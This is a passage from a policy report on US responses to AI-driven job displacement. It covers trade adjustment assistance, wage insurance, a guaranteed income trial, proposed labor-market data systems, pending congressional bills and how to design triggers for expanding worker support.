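The larger problem with TAA was its reach. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, with serious economic and political consequences. Hyman's $50,000 figure therefore measures only what the program did for people who got in. A new version with the same petitions and investigators could help its participants a lot but still miss most of the people AI displaces.

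Congress is considering a study of how to do better. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a Senate bill from December 2025, would have the Labor Department examine designs for a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program. Under section 402, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), the department would have to publish the results within two years of the bill becoming law, with up to $1 million to spend. The questions include:

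- what data and how much evidence should qualify someone as affected by AI;
- whether workers should petition alone or in groups, and whether some could get preliminary approval;
- whether the department could use AI to help decide petitions;
- what different kinds of assistance would cost, and what good and harm they would do;
- how pilots with random assignment could test the program.

The bill refers to "job-seekers impacted by artificial intelligence" as well as dislocated workers. That wording could cover a graduate who never got a first job, whom TAA would have excluded. A Senate subcommittee heard testimony on the bill in July 2026 (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Even if the bill passed now, the study could take until late 2028, and Congress would then have to create the program.

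Manning suggested something similar nine months before the bill appeared, but there is no sign that the provision came from him. Before Manning, the Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed extending TAA to jobs lost to technology, using a Labor Department list of affected occupations together with information about each layoff.

### Whether the cause of a layoff should matter

Some economists think an AI-specific program is the wrong approach. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist argues that unemployment insurance already exists in every state, covers workers in all industries and can respond to shocks nobody predicted. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," the economist writes. The essay addresses such programs in general and does not mention Manning.

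The essay's best example is radiology. About a decade ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them, yet the profession is more popular than ever. A special fund for displaced radiologists would have been a waste. Programs for coders or young graduates could also be a waste if the job losses fell on mid-career workers instead.

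Fairness supports the same conclusion. If one bookkeeper is replaced by software and another is laid off because their employer lost its customers to a rival using the same software, both lost their jobs because of AI, but only the first could easily prove it. Kathryn Edwards, an economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, makes the related point that the country already has plenty of unemployed people it has chosen not to help. She would start by overhauling unemployment insurance and health care.

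The case for extra help is that some layoffs do much more lasting damage than others. A waiter who loses a job when one restaurant closes can usually find similar work, and a few months of benefits may be enough. A secretary whose whole occupation is shrinking may have to change careers and accept lower pay for good. The essay in The Argument cites the telephone operators who suffered when automation took their jobs. Equitable Growth agrees that the system needs repair but argues that even a repaired version would fall short in a large structural change, because it was designed for temporary spells between jobs.

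There is also a political argument for compensating people who lose out from a change that benefits the country. The Progressive Policy Institute describes TAA as part of a bargain in which the country opened up to trade and the government committed to helping vulnerable workers. A similar bargain might make the public more willing to accept AI, as Manning wants. But TAA's record weakens this argument, because the program left out many of the people it was supposed to compensate and Congress let it lapse.

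On balance, the critics are right that aid shouldn't depend on why someone lost a job, but less convincing when they argue that unemployment insurance is enough. An agency can see that a worker's new job pays $10,000 less without knowing why they lost the old one. Wage insurance open to every displaced worker would direct money to people whose pay fell sharply, whether because of AI, trade or a recession. It would not help people who never found another job, who would still need longer benefits or training. The Century Foundation's plan goes partway, with a universal program for permanently displaced workers, but it would still require the cause of each job loss to be certified.

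Manning supports both routes, which can be combined by giving general benefits to everyone who qualifies and additional help to those who face a harder move. He does not appear to have said which he would choose if Congress would pay for only one, and he and the critics might actually disagree on that choice.

### Guaranteed income

A guaranteed income avoids the question of cause, because recipients don't have to show why they need the money, or even that they have lost a job. It would also reach people nobody has hired. Manning worked on a randomized trial of this policy before joining GovAI. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) thank him in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* for his work at OpenResearch, the nonprofit research group behind the study. He is not an author of the paper.

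He does not appear to have said publicly whether displaced workers should get cash of this kind. None of the publications on his GovAI profile is about it, and his March 2025 proposals do not include it. He helped run a trial, but that does not show whether he supports the policy.

The trial gave 1,000 low-income people in two states $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40. Their average household income was about $29,900 a year before the trial, so the $1,000 payments raised it by around 40 percent. About 96 percent of participants answered the final survey, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the results.

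Compared with the control group, people who got $1,000 a month were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market and worked one to two hours less a week. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,800 lower. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by around 29 cents, so its total income still rose by around 71 cents.

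Vivalt and colleagues found that cash payments brought no improvement in job quality, and they could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. The payments had no significant effect on degrees, though younger participants may have pursued more education. Supporters of cash payments often hope that recipients will use the security to hold out for better jobs or go back to school. Participants increased their leisure time more than any other use of their time. They also reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

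Smaller trials have produced more favorable employment results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute review, covers 30 randomized pilots with published employment results and finds that the share of people employed rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Chance affects the results of small pilots more, so the OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than most of them. Neither result suggests that people would stop working in large numbers.

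It is harder to say what these results mean for people displaced by AI. The trial's participants were poor and fairly young, and most had not just lost an office job; a 58-year-old secretary, for example, could not have taken part. Working slightly less is also a smaller concern when there are too few jobs, because someone else may take the hours. But when jobs are available, wage insurance has better evidence than guaranteed income for getting people back to work. Eligible workers in the TAA study spent less time out of work, while the guaranteed income lengthened the average spell without a job by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months in the control group.

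## Measuring disruption so that help can expand in time

Longer benefits or wage insurance can start small and grow, but only if someone can tell when to expand them. Manning wanted his adjustment assistance program to grow "as needed based on AI automation and job transition data", and in March 2025 the government's figures on both had large gaps. Five of the eight proposals he sent the White House were therefore about data:

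- Regular business surveys on AI use. From September 2023 to February 2024, the Census Bureau added questions about AI and hiring to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers tens of thousands of firms. Manning called the results the best monthly estimate of how many American businesses use AI. He asked the White House budget office to approve the questions' return.
- Quarterly figures on moves between occupations. Existing figures tracked moves between industries. If a clerk leaves a hospital for the same job at a school, industry data show a change, but if the clerk becomes a nursing assistant at the hospital, they show nothing.
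- Close tracking of high-risk occupations, including AI adoption, hiring and job separations. This would also show whether predictions about vulnerable workers, including Manning's own, were any good.
- Usage reports from AI companies. Anthropic had started publishing anonymized data in its Economic Index, and Manning wanted more companies to do so. He especially wanted figures on business use and on high-volume use through APIs, the connections that let a company's software call an AI model automatically.
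- Faster access for researchers. Getting permission to use confidential Census data takes months, and some researchers must then travel to a designated facility. Manning suggested secure remote access.

### An illustration: office clerks

Suppose AI systems become good enough to do most filing, data entry and routine correspondence, and within a year employers cut the number of general office clerks by 20 percent. There are about 2.5 million clerks, so 500,000 jobs would disappear. Suppose employers cut 200,000 of those jobs through layoffs and the other 300,000 by not replacing clerks who retire or quit.

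1. AI companies would probably see the change first, as businesses sent them much more clerical work. But usage logs record tasks, not jobs. Some of the increase could come from small firms that never employed a clerk.
2. Business surveys might pick it up a few weeks later. The answers depend heavily on the question, though. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking only about AI used to produce goods or services and began asking about any business function. Reported use rose from 10 to 17 percent, as Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, told the Senate. A program set to expand at 15 percent would have expanded because of a change in wording.
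3. Job postings and payroll records would show employers hiring fewer clerks. This is the best chance of noticing the 300,000 empty jobs, which layoff figures would miss. Higher interest rates could produce the same pattern.
4. Transition data would show whether the laid-off clerks had found other work, and in which occupations. That takes at least a few months, because nobody can tell in the first weeks whether someone is between jobs or stuck.
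5. Officials would then decide whether to expand support, or ask Congress for the money.

If the cuts came at an even pace from January and officials became convinced by the transition figures only at the end of September, 375,000 of the 500,000 jobs would already be gone. Usage and hiring data could give an earlier warning, but they are easier to misread.

Some clerks might also disappear from payroll data without being out of work. Palagashvili found that solo self-employment rose by 20 percent between 2022–2023 and 2025 in the ten most AI-exposed occupations but barely changed in the ten least exposed. She does not claim that AI caused the difference. Federal household surveys can't show whether a former clerk with two freelance clients is thriving or desperate.

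### The AI Workforce Research Hub

Most of these data already exist somewhere, but different companies and agencies hold them. The July 2025 AI Action Plan told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effects on workers. In December 2025, GovAI and the Foundation for American Innovation published a plan for it, the *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* paper listed on Manning's profile. GovAI's plan has four parts:

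1. The Hub would get anonymized usage statistics from AI developers, in a form that researchers could link to employment, earnings and hiring in each occupation.
2. It would get figures on jobs, wages and hiring from payroll and recruitment companies, such as ADP and LinkedIn.
3. Federal agencies would add AI questions to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, and ask businesses how much they spend on AI in the Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The Census Bureau would also keep the AI questions in its business survey.
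4. A small committee of volunteer economists would analyze the combined data and publish regular forecasts.

Linking the usage and payroll data matters most. In the clerk example, usage data can show that AI is doing clerical work and payroll data can show that clerks are losing jobs, but researchers need to link the two to check whether clerical employment fell fastest where AI use grew fastest. Such a pattern would not prove AI was the cause, but it would be much better evidence than either dataset on its own.

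The Labor Department missed the first launch date for its AI workforce hub. The department's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* (2025) gave January 2026 as the planned date, but in April a department official was still promising the hub in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). By August the department had signed data-sharing agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said it would publish the findings, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026).

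The government has made some progress on the first two parts of the plan. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page describes the Hub as still to come, but lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data. They include four of the six AI developers GovAI suggested, but not Anthropic or xAI. They also include two of the four payroll and hiring companies it suggested, LinkedIn and Indeed, but not ADP or Revelio Labs. ADP's absence is a loss because its payroll records produced some of the best early evidence on young workers. The Census Bureau has kept asking businesses about AI, as Manning wanted. It is unclear whether his proposals influenced any of this, because the Action Plan already called for the Hub and other people wanted similar data.

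The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that companies that share data voluntarily may not be typical, and that firms with the most sensitive effects on workers may decline to share. A company that has just replaced half its clerks, for example, has a good reason to withhold its records. The federal surveys in the third part are therefore more important than they look, even though they are slower.

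### Six bills in Congress

In GovAI's June 2026 brief, Mittal and Manning reviewed six bills, introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on the labor market. The bills mostly offer better data or training.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is the most direct attempt to count AI job losses. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, covered employers would report every quarter how many layoffs, new hires, unfilled positions and retraining decisions were "substantially" due to AI. The Labor Department would publish the results and analyze the net effect on employment twice a year.

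The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would build much of the system Manning asked for. It would establish the Hub in law and add questions on AI to three federal surveys. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. According to the bill text in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), the Census Bureau would also run a pilot tracking moves between occupations, covering at least 15 of them. But the Bureau would have up to 18 months after the bill became law to publish the first figures, and the bill authorizes no additional money for the Hub. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* reports that the bill does include $6 million for a contest that rewards accurate short-term forecasts, and the results would at least show which forecasters deserve attention.

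The Workforce of the Future Act appears to be the Democratic bill that Nextgov describes without naming. It would fund reports on which industries, occupations and demographic groups AI is likely to affect. It would also authorize up to $160 million for teacher development and recruitment and up to $90 million for workers most affected by AI. The AI Workforce Training Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026 mainly address training, and the Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026 would create a commission.

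Mittal and Manning doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify in advance the workers it will displace. They also doubt that the bills' programs could grow fast enough, and the sums involved support that doubt. In the hypothetical case, $90 million divided among 200,000 laid-off clerks comes to $450 each, while the old wage insurance program paid up to $10,000 per worker.

All six were still proposals when GovAI published its brief. The July 2026 Senate hearing on the bipartisan PREPARE Act focused mostly on data and skills. Witnesses largely played down mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Palagashvili backed the bill but wanted Congress to go further by linking firms' answers about AI to their hiring and pay records. House members have also released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial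 Intelligence Act of 2026. It includes provisions on layoffs and on monitoring AI's effects on the labor market, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*.

### What should set off more help

If Congress creates a program that expands when employers report enough layoffs caused by AI, employers often won't know which layoffs to report. When a company buys an AI system, loses a big customer and reorganizes its back office in the same quarter, there may be no fact about which of these caused a particular clerk to lose their job.

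They also have reasons to give misleading answers. A chief executive may blame AI for layoffs because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad press. Palagashvili cites a survey in which more than 95 percent of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. That may well be accurate, but self-reports are unreliable evidence if the firms that cut jobs would rather not say why.

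In the clerk example, if employers blamed AI for half of the layoffs, the official count would be 100,000, a fifth of the jobs lost, so a trigger set at 150,000 would never activate. The Clarity Act's reports would also cover unfilled positions, which is an improvement, but a manager would still have to decide whether a vacancy was "substantially" due to AI.

A trigger based on the general unemployment rate doesn't require determining why jobs were lost, but like the Extended Benefits triggers, it could miss losses confined to a few occupations. Even if every lost clerical job left someone unemployed, the national rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of an ordinary slowdown.

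Tracking employment in each occupation, regardless of why jobs are lost, would probably work better. Support could expand when employment in an occupation falls, say, 5 percentage points further than employment overall. If the clerks' jobs disappeared at an even pace, they would reach that threshold in about three months, and support would expand once the figures were published. In a recession that cut all employment by 5 percent and clerical employment by 6 percent, the gap would be only one point, and ordinary unemployment insurance would provide most of the support. Offshoring might also trigger the expansion, but clerks who lost their jobs that way would need help too.

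California already monitors something similar with a tool, launched in June 2026, that tracks unemployment claims from workers in highly exposed occupations. Padilla reports in *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* that the first results showed no evidence of a statewide rise. Claims data can arrive quickly and don't require anyone to attribute a job loss to AI, but they miss graduates who never got a job and people who don't apply. Small occupations are harder to track by survey. The country has only about 155,000 legal secretaries, so a national survey may reach too few of them to tell a real decline from chance. Palagashvili wants employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file, which would help a lot.

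In June 2026 the Labor Department tried doing without a trigger. It announced retraining grants for dislocated workers, and any area can apply without documenting a mass layoff or similar event. The Congressional Research Service explains that participants don't have to show that they lost their jobs because of AI. This avoids the problem of attributing job losses to AI, but the grants don't grow automatically when more people lose work.

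### Preparing for several scenarios

To deal with uncertainty about the size of the shock, Manning proposed a planning group in March 2025 that would agree on metrics and responses beforehand. It would also give agencies ways to change rules, funding and support programs as the figures changed. Manning has not published a schedule of responses, but as an illustration, a modest decline in clerical jobs might lead to more frequent surveys, a steeper one to longer benefits, and losses across many office occupations to a much larger national program.

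Others are now doing some of this planning. The Action Plan asks the Hub to plan for a range of possible AI impacts, and the PREPARE Act would make that a legal duty. A bipartisan commission chaired by Gina Raimondo and former House speaker Paul Ryan intends to spend about a year writing policy playbooks for several possible AI futures, according to Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. The commission can recommend a response but has no power to pay benefits.

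It matters a great deal whether support expands automatically or needs an official's approval. Sonderling, who runs the department that would probably make the decision, expects AI mostly to augment jobs and create new ones. He may be right, but an official with that view could reasonably read the first bad quarter as noise. Support would expand sooner under an automatic rule, but the rule would risk spending money on a false alarm and would need statistics that both parties trust. That trust is scarce. In 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data, and fewer people now respond to the bureau's surveys.

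Manning does not appear to have said which kind of rule he prefers. His published proposals do not include benefit levels, costs, a funding source, a threshold for expanding support, or a point at which the extra help should end. That end point would be difficult to set if an occupation never recovered. He wanted experts and agencies to work out many of these details, but even if a planning group agreed on every metric, it would have no program to expand unless Congress had authorized the program and its funding.
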